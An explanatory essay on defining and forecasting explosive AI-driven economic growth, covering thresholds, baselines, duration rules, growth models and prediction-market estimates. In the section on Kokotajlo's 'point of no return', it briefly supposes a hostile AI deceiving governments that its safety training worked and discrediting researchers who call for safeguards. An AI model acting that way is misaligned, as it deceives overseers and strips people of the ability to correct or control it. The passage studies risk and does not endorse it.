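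If the series had started in 1982, the highest earlier figure would have been the one for 1992, and the 1993 figure would have exceeded it by 31 percent. A war recovery would then have passed the strictest one-year rule, including its baseline requirement.

Whether a rule uses total output or output per person also matters. Kuwait's population grew very fast in the 1970s. Output per person fell 46 percent between 1972 and 1978, while total output, in FRED's *Real GDP at Constant National Prices for Kuwait*, fell only about 22 percent. A per-person peak from before a wave of immigration can be almost impossible to exceed, even for an economy that is doing well. The August 2026 bet uses output per person, but the American population grows too slowly for the choice of measure to matter much over seven years.

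The length of the record matters less for the world as a whole. World output has risen in nearly every year since 1950, so the previous peak is almost always in one of the last two years.

### Three spikes that a baseline doesn't exclude

Ireland's statistical office announced in July 2016 that the economy had grown by 26.3 percent in 2015, a figure later revised to about 25 percent. Activity in Irish shops, offices and building sites had grown far less. Multinational companies had moved patents and other intellectual property to their Irish subsidiaries, largely for tax reasons, so profits from products made elsewhere now counted as Irish output. Aircraft leasing companies had also moved assets there.

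Ireland had no slump in 2014 to recover from, so the previous-peak rule gives the same 25 percent. It passes at thresholds of 15 and 20 percent and fails at 30 percent. At 25 percent, the result would depend on which data release the judge used.

Guyana's boom was new growth rather than a rebound. The country began pumping oil from a huge offshore field in December 2019. World Bank figures put its GDP growth at about 43 percent in 2020, 20 percent in 2021, 63 percent in 2022, 34 percent in 2023 and 43 percent in 2024. Output rose more than fivefold in five years and reached a new peak every year. Much of the money goes to foreign oil companies, but GDP counts what a country produces, regardless of who receives the income.

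The American war economy is the only one of the three spikes that occurred in a large country. Output rose by 17 to 19 percent a year in 1941, 1942 and 1943, as the government bought vast numbers of ships, aircraft and munitions. The country therefore met a 15 percent threshold three years running. It didn't double its output in any four-year period, though it came within about 12 percent of doing so.

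A duration requirement easily excludes Ireland, because any three-year window that contains 2015 has annualised growth of only about 11 or 12 percent, and growth fell back to low single figures in 2016. The requirement does not exclude Guyana, which would pass an average rule, an every-year rule at 20 percent and a four-year doubling rule. The war economy passes a rule that requires three years at 15 percent but fails one that requires three years at 20 percent.

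Measuring growth for the whole world excludes all three. Even 18 percent growth in an economy the size of the United States would add only about 4.5 percentage points to world growth. Much of the Irish rise also wasn't new production. When a company moves its patents from one country to another, the associated output moves from the first country's accounts to the second's, and the two changes should roughly cancel in a world total.

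A rule that measures world growth still needs a previous-peak baseline, because a global catastrophe would be followed by a global rebound. With that baseline, it classifies every episode in the table correctly, whatever window it uses. This is a strong argument for using world growth to answer questions about the world, and for being careful with questions about single countries.

### Clauses about the cause of growth

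Another option is to write the cause into the rule. Manifold's *Developed country GDP grows > 20% due to AI by 2030* (2025) requires one year of growth above 20 percent "due to AI" in a country with more than 2 million people and a score above 0.80 on the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure of income, education and life expectancy.

The population minimum sensibly excludes Guyana, which has fewer than a million people, and most of the places where a single oil field or casino resort could produce such a figure. But according to the market's description, no developed country has ever reached growth of 20 to 30 percent, and Ireland did so in 2015, with more than 4 million people and one of the highest development scores in the world. If the market had existed then, only the requirement that the growth be "due to AI" would have kept Ireland's growth from resolving it to yes.

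Requiring that growth be due to AI would have ruled out Ireland's GDP spike in 2015, but it might not rule out a similar spike in the future. Suppose a leading AI company moved its models and patents to a subsidiary in Dublin or Singapore, and its profits from customers all over the world began to appear in that country's output. GDP might rise by 20 percent or more. The rise would be due to AI in one sense, since without the AI there would be no profits to move, but all that would have changed is where the profits were recorded.

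Requiring that growth be "due to" AI can't replace a baseline either. If an AI system helped someone carry out a cyberattack that shut down power grids for months, and output then rose by 25 percent once power was restored, the growth would be a rebound. But one could argue that AI had caused it, particularly if AI had also helped repair the grid. The judge would have to decide what "due to" means when the same technology caused the slump and sped up the recovery.

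Statistical agencies don't publish growth by cause, so someone always has to judge whether a clause like this has been met. That would probably be easy in a large world boom. It is difficult in marginal cases, such as a year of 16 percent growth in one country with an AI industry, new oil and a weak previous year, and people with money on the outcome will disagree about those cases. Barnett's markets and the August 2026 bet avoid the difficulty by leaving cause out, but they would also pay out on a boom that had nothing to do with AI.

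The case for requiring that AI caused the growth is stronger for a definition of "transformative AI" than for a bet. Without that requirement, the growth figure is only evidence that transformative AI has arrived.

### What a long slump does to the previous-peak rule

The previous-peak rule counts all growth above the old peak as new, but some of it can be recovery. During a slump, the economy's capacity to produce may keep growing, because people go on inventing things, training workers and building better machines. When demand returns, output can go straight past the old peak to the level it would have reached without the slump.

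Suppose capacity grows at a rate c and the slump lasts n years. Full recovery then takes output above the old peak by

(1 + c)ⁿ − 1.

Setting this equal to a threshold x and solving for n gives the length of slump that could trigger a false positive:

n = ln(1 + x) / ln(1 + c).

If capacity grows 2 percent a year, the rebound from a slump of about 7 years can cross a 15 percent growth threshold. At 3 percent capacity growth, a rebound can cross a 30 percent threshold after a slump of about 9 years. Among the rules in use, the most vulnerable to this error is a 15 percent threshold for world output, as in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. World capacity grows roughly 3 percent a year, so a rebound could cross that threshold after a slump of a little under 5 years.

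The first of these cases fits the August 2026 bet, since 2 percent is close to the long-run growth of American output per person. The bet's rebound clause wouldn't protect Moll and Ho from a seven-year depression that ended all at once. They can probably accept that risk, because the bet covers only a little over seven years. The depression would have to start almost immediately, and the recovery would have to come just before the deadline.

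The recovery also has to be sudden, because each year above the old peak sets a new one. Suppose an economy's output peaks at 100, then stays at 90 while its capacity grows from 100 at 3 percent a year. After nine years, capacity is 130.5. If output jumps from 90 to 130.5 in the ninth year, it is 30.5 percent above the previous peak and just passes a 30 percent rule. If output instead reaches only 110 in the ninth year and returns to capacity in the tenth, at 134, the gains over the previous peak are 10 percent and 22 percent, which fail a 30 percent rule, though the second still passes a 15 percent rule.

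West Germany had only the first ingredient. Its industrial capacity had survived the war, and output was far below that capacity. But Eichengreen and Ritschl describe a recovery that was delayed at first by shortages of coal and transport and continued well into the 1950s. By the time German output passed its wartime peak, it was growing at about 7 percent a year, and no single year's output was far above that of every earlier year.

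The United States came closer in 1941. Its output had regained the 1929 level by about 1936 but fell again in 1938, and unemployment was still around 15 percent in 1940. Idle factories and workers were therefore available when the government started ordering weapons. The 17 to 19 percent growth that followed came partly from new capacity and partly from the delayed end of the Depression. The previous-peak rule would have counted nearly all of this growth, because output had been setting new peaks since 1939.

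A stricter rule could plug the leak by letting the peak grow. If M is again the previous peak and k is the number of years since the economy reached it, output would have to satisfy

Y > 1.3 × M × (1 + c)^(k − 1).

When the economy grew last year, k is 1 and the rule is the same as Erdil and Besiroglu's. In the example with a nine-year slump, the target rises from 130 to about 165. A full recovery to 130.5 would fall well short of that, and only growth far beyond the economy's old trend would count. The parties would have to agree on c in advance, but an error of half a point in c makes little difference over a short slump.

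The correction makes the rule even slower to count an AI boom that starts in a depression. A fixed c of 3 percent can also set the target too high, because capacity doesn't always keep growing in a slump. Firms that stop investing end up with older machines, and people who are out of work for years lose skills.

The correction is hardly needed for world output. The world economy regained its 2019 level in 2021, and no global slump since 1950 has lasted close to five years. Long slumps are fairly common in single countries, so a question that tracks one country's output for decades with a 15 percent threshold could reasonably include the correction.

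## How long AI-driven growth might last and how late each rule registers it

Requiring fast growth to last longer excludes flukes and one-time jumps, but it also delays recognition of a real acceleration. How much the delay matters depends on how the growth unfolds. A boom that ends within a year or two may never meet a long duration requirement, and if growth keeps speeding up, the economy can quadruple before the required period ends.

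### Three growth paths

Suppose world output grows 3 percent a year through year 0, and then takes one of three paths. On the accelerating path, the growth rate rises by half each year, to 4.5 percent in year 1, 6.75 percent in year 2 and so on. On the one-off path, output grows 35 percent in year 1 and 3 percent in every later year. On the steady path, it grows 20 percent every year from year 1.

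The accelerating path looks like this.

| Year | Growth | Output (100 in year 0) | Multiple of output four years earlier | Annualised rate over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 104.5 | 1.14 | 3.3% |
| 2 | 6.8% | 111.6 | 1.18 | 4.0% |
| 3 | 10.1% | 122.8 | 1.27 | 5.4% |
| 4 | 15.2% | 141.5 | 1.42 | 7.8% |
| 5 | 22.8% | 173.7 | 1.66 | 11.7% |
| 6 | 34.2% | 233.1 | 2.09 | 17.4% |
| 7 | 51.3% | 352.6 | 2.87 | 25.9% |
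| 8 | 76.9% | 623.7 | 4.41 | 38.4% |

Output first exceeds 115 percent of its previous peak in year 4 and 130 percent in year 6. By year 6, it has also doubled within four years. Average growth over five years doesn't reach 30 percent until year 8. Between year 4 and year 8, the world economy more than quadruples.

The same calculation for the other two paths gives the first year that satisfies each rule.

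| Rule | Accelerating path | One-off path | Steady path |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year above 115% of the previous peak | Year 4 | Year 1 | Year 1 |
| One year above 130% of the previous peak | Year 6 | Year 1 | Never |
| Output doubles within four years | Year 6 | Never | Year 4 |
| Five-year average of 30% | Year 8 | Never | Never |
| Ten-year average of 10% | Year 6 | Never | Year 5 |

Some of these rules can be ranked from lenient to strict. A year above 130 percent of the previous peak is also above 115 percent. Doubling within four years requires average growth of at least 18.9 percent a year, so growth must exceed 15 percent in at least one of those years. Growth can't average 30 percent over five years unless it reaches 30 percent in at least one of them.

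But the 130 percent rule and the four-year doubling can't be ordered this way, because the one-off path satisfies only the 130 percent rule and the steady path satisfies only the doubling. Switching from the 130 percent rule to the doubling to be more cautious lengthens the window, but it also lowers the required annual growth rate from 30 percent to 18.9 percent. An economy growing steadily at 20 percent a year would therefore meet the doubling rule but not the 130 percent rule.

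The ten-year average, from one of the Metaculus questions, has by far the longest window in the table but isn't the slowest rule, because its threshold is so low. A world that grew 12 percent a year for decades would satisfy it in year 8 but never satisfy any of the other four. The one-off path averages 5.8 percent over its best ten years, so it would miss even the companion question's 6 percent threshold.

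### When the boom begins in a disaster

None of these paths includes a slump. Suppose instead that a disaster cuts world output by 40 percent and AI then raises it by 31 percent a year.

| Years after the low point | Output | Growth on the year before | Compared with the previous peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 | −40% | −40% |
| 1 | 78.6 | +31% | −21% |
| 2 | 103.0 | +31% | +3% |
| 3 | 134.9 | +31% | +31% |

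The boom would not meet the 130 percent rule until the third year. If it ended after two years, it would never meet the rule, although AI would have raised output by 72 percent. The same clause that excludes rebounds causes this false negative.

Longer windows don't avoid the problem if they use the same baseline. A doubling measured from the low point is complete in year 3, but a doubling of the old peak takes until year 5. A five-year average of 30 percent moves from year 5 to year 7. The delay is two years in each case, because that is how long output takes to regain its peak. For a fall of a fraction d followed by growth at rate g, the recovery takes

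ln(1/(1 − d)) / ln(1 + g)

years. At 31 percent growth, that is 1.9 years after a fall of 40 percent, and about one year after a fall of 23 percent.

This seems acceptable for a bet. Kuwait's output per person grew by 51 and then 31 percent after the Gulf War without AI, and a judge looking only at growth figures couldn't have told that recovery from an AI-driven boom. It is a bigger problem for a definition of transformative AI. West Germany needed about a decade to get back to its wartime peak, so an AI that rebuilt a ruined world economy in two years would have done something extraordinary, but the rule wouldn't count it as transformative until growth had gone well beyond the old peak. A deadline makes this worse, because a boom still in progress when the question closes doesn't count.

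### Waiting for the statistics

These tables show the years in which the growth happens, but the figures are published later. The American statistical agency publishes its first estimate about a month after a quarter ends and normally revises it twice in the following two months. World totals take longer because they depend on national accounts from nearly every country. A reasonably complete figure for a calendar year tends to appear in the spring or summer of the next year.

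At 3 percent growth, the wait for confirmation matters little. On the accelerating path, growth reaches 51 percent in year 7, or about 11 percent a quarter, so the world economy would be noticeably larger by the time anyone could confirm that year 6 had passed the 130 percent mark. The five-year average could not be confirmed until year 9, when growth would be 115 percent a year.

Revisions matter most where growth only just clears the threshold. On the accelerating path, growth in year 4 passes the 115 percent rule by 0.2 percentage points, so a small downward revision would move the date to year 5. The date under the 130 percent rule is less sensitive to revisions, because growth by year 6 is more than 4 points above the 30 percent threshold.

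One bad estimate usually has little effect on a doubling rule, but a small error that persists can prevent the rule from being met. On the steady path, output grows 2.07-fold every four years, just over the threshold. If statisticians missed 1.1 points of growth every year, measured growth would be 18.9 percent, output would appear to rise 1.999-fold in four years, and the published figures would never show a doubling within that time. An error of that size is easy to imagine if new AI services are hard to price. Statisticians revised British growth in the year to mid-2021 by 3.5 points, even though that economy was full of familiar products.

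### How long fast growth lasts in economic models

No past boom had workers that could be manufactured, so estimates of how long AI-driven growth would last have to come from models. Many of these models contain the feedback loop described in Tom Davidson's study for Open Philanthropy. For most of history, more ideas raised output, more output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. That loop broke around 1880, when richer families started having fewer children, and growth in the leading economies stopped accelerating. If AI can replace human labour, more output can again provide more workers, and growth then sustains itself until something else runs short.

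Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, simulates such a loop. Investment buys computing power, more computing power lets AI take over more tasks, automation raises output, and part of the output goes back into investment. While automation is under way, growth runs at 2 to 20 times the recent rate of about 3 percent, depending on the settings, and the gains arrive over roughly a decade. Ten years at the low end, 6 percent, would raise output by 79 percent and satisfy none of the five rules in the table, while ten years at the high end, 60 percent, would raise it 110-fold and satisfy them all.

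Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, reports that GATE's default settings produce growth of 30 percent a year by 2035. Potlogea and Ho report that the same settings give 23 percent for 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. The default path also has the world investing $25 trillion in AI in 2025, some 50 times the amount promised for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. The dates therefore deserve little weight, but the shape of the path is more useful. If growth climbed gradually from 23 percent in 2027 to 30 percent in 2035, output would double within four years by 2030 at the latest. The supposedly slower doubling rule would therefore be met about five years before growth in any single year reached 30 percent.

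Potlogea and Ho also tried to slow growth in the model by assuming that AI companies capture only part of the value of their research, that investors doubt whether full automation is possible, and that workers can't move out of automated tasks. With all three assumptions, growth is 12 percent when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, which is below every one-year threshold in use. Growth still becomes explosive around full automation.

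Physical limits end the boom in GATE, but not soon. Epoch AI's documentation caps the world's computing at 2 × 10³⁸ operations a year, assuming that computers can use at most 1 percent of the energy the Earth radiates. The computing available for running AI starts at 10²⁸ operations a year, so it could double 34 times before reaching the cap. Improvements in chip efficiency also slow gradually. Halfway to maximum efficiency, counted in powers of ten, the same research effort yields half as much growth in efficiency. These limits are too remote to help in choosing between a one-year window and a five-year window.

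The GATE model is a better guide to the approach to full automation than to what follows. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), leaves out technical progress outside AI because, under many settings, including it would make output grow without bound, which the model's solution method can't handle. The length of the boom the model projects after full automation therefore depends partly on this omission.

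Epoch's documentation calls these numbers conditional forecasts, not Epoch's predictions. According to Cunningham, Ege Erdil, the model's lead author, has said he doesn't personally predict average American growth of 30 percent over the next ten years, because he expects growth of that kind to take longer and because the model could be wrong. That rule is very demanding, since ten years at 30 percent would multiply output almost 14-fold. Even the accelerating path doesn't average 30 percent over ten years until year 9, so someone could share Erdil's doubt and still expect several years of explosive growth within the decade. In a discussion of AI in 2040, researchers at Epoch AI spoke of growth reaching 10 percent a year by 2035, and expected economists and AI researchers to call them insane for opposite reasons.

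#### Growth that settles at 18 percent

Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) produces a much steadier boom. In their model, machines take over tasks in order of how much computing each one needs. Once no task is left that only people can do, output depends on capital alone in the long run, and it grows at the rate

(A − ρ − δ) / η,

where A is the yearly output from each unit of capital, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the rate at which capital wears out, and η measures how reluctant people are to let consumption vary over time. Korinek and Suh set these at 0.5, 0.04, 0.1 and 2, which gives 0.18, or 18 percent. The economy ends up at that rate whether full automation takes 20 years or five, and in the basic model it stays there forever.

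The model runs in continuous time, so a growth rate of 18 percent means that each year's output is 19.7 percent above the last. Output doubles in 3.9 years, just inside the doubling rule's four-year limit. A reader who takes 18 percent to be ordinary annual growth will get 4.2 years and conclude that output never doubles within four years.

On either reading, growth at that pace never satisfies the 130 percent rule. A question with a 30 percent threshold could still resolve as no even though machines can do every job and, in Cunningham's summary, wages fall by about 85 percent. A shorter or longer window wouldn't change that. For growth to settle at 30 percent a year, A would have to be about 0.67 instead of 0.5, and nobody knows what A would be in an economy run by machines.

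Korinek and Suh also simulate a "bout of automation", in which AI quickly takes over a large share of tasks and the rest only slowly. At first there is too little capital for machines to do every task they could, so labour is abundant and wages collapse. Around year 9, enough capital has built up to make labour scarce again, and wages recover. The fast phase presumably also lasts about nine years. The boom would be temporary, but long enough for a window of three to five years to register it.

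Korinek and Suh find that growth from accumulating capital eventually ends, though very slowly, if production depends on a fixed factor, meaning something essential that can't be reproduced, such as land, minerals or energy. If that factor earns a tenth of all income, their equations imply that capital and labour together have to grow about a thousandfold to halve the return on capital. Starting from a return of 50 percent, that would slow consumption growth from 18 percent to 5.5 percent a year, by which time output would have risen about 500-fold. In a separate simulation where AI also automates research, growth accelerates, and output approaches infinity shortly after year 10. They expect fixed factors to prevent that in reality, but they can't say when because they don't combine the two effects in one model.

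#### Bottlenecks and the speed of automation

The economist Charles Jones expects tasks that improve slowly to limit growth long before scarce minerals do. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises his recent work, some of it with Christopher Tonetti. In the models from that work, AI can automate the production of both goods and ideas, but the tasks complement one another, so the slow-improving ones become "weak links" that limit everything else.

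The formula Erdil and Besiroglu use for a one-time jump also shows what a lasting boom would require. When ρ, their measure of the strength of the bottlenecks, is −1, output is proportional to 1/f², where f is the share of tasks that still need people. To keep output growing 30 percent a year, f has to shrink by about 12 percent a year. The first 12 percent might be easy. After ten years, people would be doing only 27 percent of the original tasks, presumably the hardest to automate, and AI would still have to take over an eighth of what was left each year. Growth would slow if automation slowed at that point.

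Bottlenecks therefore don't put a fixed limit on how long growth lasts. *Bridging Distant Ideas* contrasts Jones's work with a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues, in which runaway growth can occur despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. The two sides disagree mainly about the pace of automation. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu also list slow automation and regulation among the main objections to their case. If slow adoption and cautious regulators spread even a hundredfold rise in output over 50 years, growth would average 9.6 percent a year, which wouldn't qualify under any of the five rules.

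Past technologies spread slowly. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) gives 40 years for electrification and 20 for computers. If AI doubled output once over 40 years, it would add only about 1.8 percentage points a year to growth during that time. The article also sketches an explosive case in which growth is 2 percent in year 1, 8 percent in year 5 and 25 percent in year 10. If growth rises smoothly between those points, it passes 15 percent in year 8, but output in year 10 is still slightly less than double its level four years earlier.

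AI progress could speed up much more abruptly than economic output. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) considers what happens once AI does all AI research. The outcome depends on a number, r, which is above 1 if the growing supply of AI researchers outweighs the rising difficulty of finding improvements. The paper cites Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r for three areas of AI research, which range from 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. The whole speed-up could be over before annual growth figures reflected any of it.

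None of these models produces anything like the one-off path, in which growth reaches 35 percent for a single year. In the models, growth either stays fast for most of a decade or longer, or never gets very fast. Real economies are less smooth than models, and an AI that took over a batch of tasks and then stalled could still cause such a jump. But if the models are roughly right, requiring three to five fast years would exclude few real booms. The main drawback would be the delay in recognizing them. The choice of growth rate seems to matter more, because growth in several plausible booms settles between 10 and 20 percent.

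### Whether the growth comes too late to matter

A delay of a few years matters only if people could have used the time. Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that the events that matter most may happen before world output accelerates at all. He cares about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. That point could come well before any visible catastrophe.

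Kokotajlo reasons that faster growth and the point of no return are both effects of AI's abilities, but that each requires its own set of abilities and follows them after its own delay. Someone who expects the two to coincide would have to show that both the abilities and the delays are similar, and he sees little reason to think they are.

He gives several reasons why growth might come second. Automating a large part of the economy requires AI that is cheaper than human workers, but a political faction could get a decisive advantage from a single system that costs a million dollars a day to run. Building factories and finding customers for new products takes years, and seizing power can be faster, as when Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. A hostile AI might not need to seize power, only to persuade governments that its safety training had worked and that the researchers calling for more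 safeguards were paranoid. Rival powers could also keep their best AI off the market, so that output stayed on trend while the technology advanced rapidly.

Kokotajlo finds a precedent in colonial history. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but growth in world output didn't accelerate much until around 1850. He warns against relying too heavily on the analogy. One obvious weakness is that the conquerors of 1700 weren't using the steam engines that later drove growth, whereas AI would be behind both the gain in power and the growth.

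In one of his scenarios, useful AI takes years to spread, and much better AI arrives before the earlier AI has affected the statistics. Annual growth then jumps from 3 percent to 300 percent without a period at 30 percent. The choice of duration would hardly matter, because output would quadruple in a year and satisfy the one-year rules and the doubling rule together, after the point of no return had passed. In another scenario, the decisive AI costs $10,000 for each hour of thought, too much to transform the economy quickly. Output later doubles in four years before it doubles in one, so the takeoff would count as slow under Christiano's test, even though people had already lost control.

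In a later comment on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo reports that Paul Christiano still expected growth to accelerate first. Christiano gave examples of how AI would shorten product development so much that companies could use each generation of AI to speed up the economy in the months or years before a much better one appeared. Kokotajlo found the examples helpful and took Christiano's objection to the colonial precedent seriously, but he didn't change his mind.

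Another, simpler reply is that a growth milestone exists to settle questions. Two people who disagree about AI need a number that both will accept afterwards, and published output figures provide one. Kokotajlo would rather judge a takeoff by factors such as whether small disasters come first as warnings, how many groups have powerful AI, and how worried people are. He admits this isn't precise, but says he prefers a vague definition of the right thing to a precise definition of the wrong one. That preference makes sense for planning how to reduce risk, but a vague definition would be a poor way to settle a bet.

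His argument weakens one argument for the one-year rule, that it gives an earlier warning. If Christiano is right, on the accelerating path the 115 percent rule gives people four more years to act than a five-year average of 30 percent, but if Kokotajlo is right, both could come too late. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) includes a scenario in which growth until 2030 is the same on the path to human extinction as on the path to a lasting AI boom, so until then nobody could tell from the output figures which path they were on.

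People who want a warning can watch other data. Kokotajlo thinks the market value of the leading AI projects is a much better signal than world output. AI Frontiers suggests tracking whether wage gaps between occupations narrow as AI spreads, whether adoption reaches heavily regulated fields such as health care, and whether research starts to yield more patents per dollar.

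## Whether the duration requirement changes forecasts

A longer duration requirement should make forecasters less confident that transformative AI will arrive by a given date. The boom might end too soon, and even a boom that lasts will meet a longer requirement later, perhaps after the deadline. On the accelerating path, for example, average growth over five years reached 30 percent two years after annual growth first did.

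It is hard to tell whether forecasters adjust for the duration requirement. No two public questions seem to differ only in duration, and forecasts of the same event often disagree by more than the few years the requirement might add.

### Estimates on Metaculus

Metaculus has growth questions with windows of one, four and ten years. The quartiles in the table enclose the middle half of the forecasters' combined probability.

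| Question | Median or probability | Quartiles | Forecasters | Date of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year above 130% of the previous peak | October 2059 | August 2038 to 2134 | 114 | February 2026 |
| A four-year doubling before 2050 | 43% | – | 92 | October 2025 |
| Ten-year average above 6% | December 2052 | December 2037 to 2123 | 36 | June 2025 |
| Highest growth in a single year this century | 11.3% | 7.2% to 28.9% | 52 | August 2026 |
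| Arrival of transformative AI | May 2040 | – | 169 | February 2026 |

The February 2026 figures come from Longterm Wiki, a reference site that keeps copies of Metaculus questions.

In mid-2025, Metaculus forecasters expected average growth over ten years to pass 6 percent in December 2052. In July, they expected 30 percent growth in a single year by October 2050. These median dates are only about two years apart, but the ten-year rule also has a much lower threshold, which could hide any effect of the longer window. One year at 30 percent, one at 10 percent and eight at 3 percent average 6.1 percent over ten years, so most booms that satisfied the one-year rule would satisfy the ten-year rule soon afterwards, whereas a decade at 7 percent would satisfy only the ten-year rule.

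The four-year doubling has the same problem. In October 2025, the 130 percent question had a lower quartile of December 2035 and a median of January 2055. If the probability rises evenly between those dates, it reaches 43 percent at the start of 2050, the same as the forecast on WilliamKiely's question about a doubling by then. Perhaps forecasters think a year of 30 percent growth would nearly always come with other fast years. But a doubling in four years needs average growth of only 18.9 percent, and the two questions have different forecasters, so the match could easily be a coincidence.

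The forecast date for transformative AI is 19 years earlier than the one for the 130 percent year. Barnett co-wrote Metaculus' *When will we have transformative AI?* (2023), and his definition that year also counted an energy boom or a collapse of the human population. If this broader definition explains the gap, forecasters must often expect one of those events to come first. A simpler explanation is that many of them forecast the arrival of very capable AI and paid little attention to the growth figure.

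### Disagreement about the same event

Forecasts can vary widely even when the rule and deadline are the same, as they are in two questions based on Barnett's bet with Bryan Caplan. In July 2025, about 30 traders on Manifold's *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%* put the chance of a qualifying year before 2043 at 45 percent. In November 2025, 43 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet* (2024) gave Caplan an 85 percent chance of winning, which leaves at most 15 percent for Barnett.

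Metaculus's forecasts are also inconsistent with each other. In October 2025, the lower quartile of its date question implied a 25 percent chance of a 130 percent year by the end of 2035. The implied chance by 2043 is higher, at about 34 percent if the probability rises evenly from the lower quartile to the median. By February 2026, the lower quartile had moved to August 2038, which still implies a chance of more than 25 percent by 2043.

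These figures can't all be right, because one event can't have a 15, 34 and 45 percent chance on the same evidence. Someone who could bet at both the lowest and highest figures would pay 15 cents for a dollar if Barnett wins and 55 cents for a dollar if he loses, for a certain profit of 30 cents. Nobody can make this trade, because Metaculus doesn't take bets and the Manifold market uses play money. Manifold traders also have little reason to tie up play money for 18 years to correct a price, so the 45 percent probably deserves the least weight.

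The question on the highest growth this century conflicts even more sharply with the date question. In Metaculus' August 2026 figures, the upper quartile for highest growth is 28.9 percent, so forecasters give less than a 25 percent chance to any year above 30 percent before 2101. Yet on the date question, forecasters give such a year an even chance by October 2059. Judging by its title, the highest-growth question doesn't exclude rebounds, so it should have the higher probability.

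A third method gives a much earlier date. In early 2026, Longterm Wiki listed a median forecast of August 2032 for artificial general intelligence, from about 1,800 Metaculus forecasters. Another 66 expected annual output to first reach 25 percent above that of every earlier year about four years later, around 2036. Medians don't add up exactly, and 25 percent is an easier threshold than 30, but that probably doesn't explain a gap of more than 20 years. Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) fits the later date better. In October 2025, its 174 forecasters gave a 58 percent chance of a year with 30 percent growth within 15 years of human-level AI. Combined with an even chance of such AI by 2032, that implies at least a 29 percent chance by 2047, which is consistent with a median in the 2050s.

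Estimates for a single question also change over time. The median for the 130 percent year moved nine years later between July 2025 and February 2026, from October 2050 to October 2059. About half of that change came after October 2025, and the number of forecasters was 114 both before and after it. On WilliamKiely's question, the estimated chance of a four-year doubling rose from 34.4 percent in December 2024, with 91 forecasters, to 43 percent ten months later, with 92. With so few forecasters, a handful of users revising their forecasts can move the result by more than a duration requirement would.

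On Manifold, some prices are inconsistent with one another. In May 2025, 16 traders on *World GDP grows by an order of magnitude in 10 years?* put the chance of a tenfold rise by 2035 at 10 percent. But traders on *Will the world economy grow by more than 10000% in a single year* have given a 14 percent chance to growth of more than a hundredfold in one year before 2035. Growth that fast would guarantee the tenfold rise unless the economy collapsed before or after it.

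### Forecasts of a 15 percent year in 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provides the best evidence on how the same people respond to different wordings of one growth rule. Its forecasts are four years old, and participants stopped updating them a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The organisers then surveyed participants between November 2022 and February 2023. Hadshar gives the median answers on whether world output would exceed 115 percent of its previous peak in any year, with the number of respondents in brackets where known.

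| Group | By 2100, tournament | By 2100, later survey | "Transformative AI" by 2070, later survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.75% | 3% (78) | 3.8% (78) |
| All experts | 19% | 10% (58) | 16% (58) |
| AI experts | 25% (5) | 5% (23) | 15% (23) |

The drop among experts from 19 to 10 percent is partly due to a change in who answered. Only ten of the experts who took the survey had answered this question in the tournament, where their median forecast was 16.9 percent. Unlike the survey, the tournament also rewarded accuracy and let teams argue over their forecasts.

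The last two columns have the same growth threshold, yet every group gave the earlier deadline a higher probability than the later one, and the AI experts gave it three times the probability. Calling the event "transformative AI" seems to have made people think about AI instead of output. If a label can triple a forecast, the effect of a small change in duration would be hard to detect by comparing answers to differently worded questions.

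Respondents also gave higher chances to the arrival of artificial general intelligence by 2070. The survey defined this as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or an equally profound change. The median forecasts were 13 percent for superforecasters and 25 percent for all experts. Superforecasters considered such AI more than three times as likely as a single year of 15 percent growth, so many of them presumably expected it to arrive without even one year of such growth. A longer duration requirement would have made little difference to those forecasters.

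Later results don't settle which group to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that progress on AI benchmarks was faster than participants expected. This is only a weak reason to distrust the 3 percent figure, since someone can underestimate AI progress and still be right that the economy will respond slowly.

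*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that in 2023 Erdil and Besiroglu gave even odds of roughly tenfold faster growth by the end of the century. Their probability is about 17 times the superforecasters'. The definitions can't explain this difference, because Erdil and Besiroglu's is stricter, with a threshold twice the tournament's.

### The odds in the bets

The stakes in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* imply a 20 percent chance that the United States will have a year of 15 percent economic growth by the end of 2033. William MacAskill and his allies presumably think the chance is higher, and Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho think it is lower, so 20 percent may not be anyone's forecast.

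Caplan's bet with Barnett implies the same probability, although it covers the whole world, requires twice as much growth and runs nine years longer. The probabilities may match because people who bet seem to prefer round odds.

Holden Karnofsky's bet with Caplan, on world output quadrupling or halving by the end of 2044, implies a probability of about 17 percent. Karnofsky can also win through a collapse, so the difference between 20 and 17 percent does not isolate the effect of requiring two doublings instead of one fast year, even though Caplan is the sceptic in both bets. One commenter on Caplan's blog put Karnofsky's chances nearer 10 percent, with the risk of war making up a large part of that.

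### What a clean test would look like

To measure the effect of duration, researchers would have to ask the same forecasters about the same growth rate, baseline and deadline, and change only how many years the growth must last. Nobody seems to have published such a test, and Cunningham's compendium of 14 forecasts from 2023 to 2025 doesn't contain one. In 12 of those forecasts, AI adds less than 3 percentage points a year to growth, so they would not meet any rule with a threshold of 15 percent or more, however long the growth had to last.

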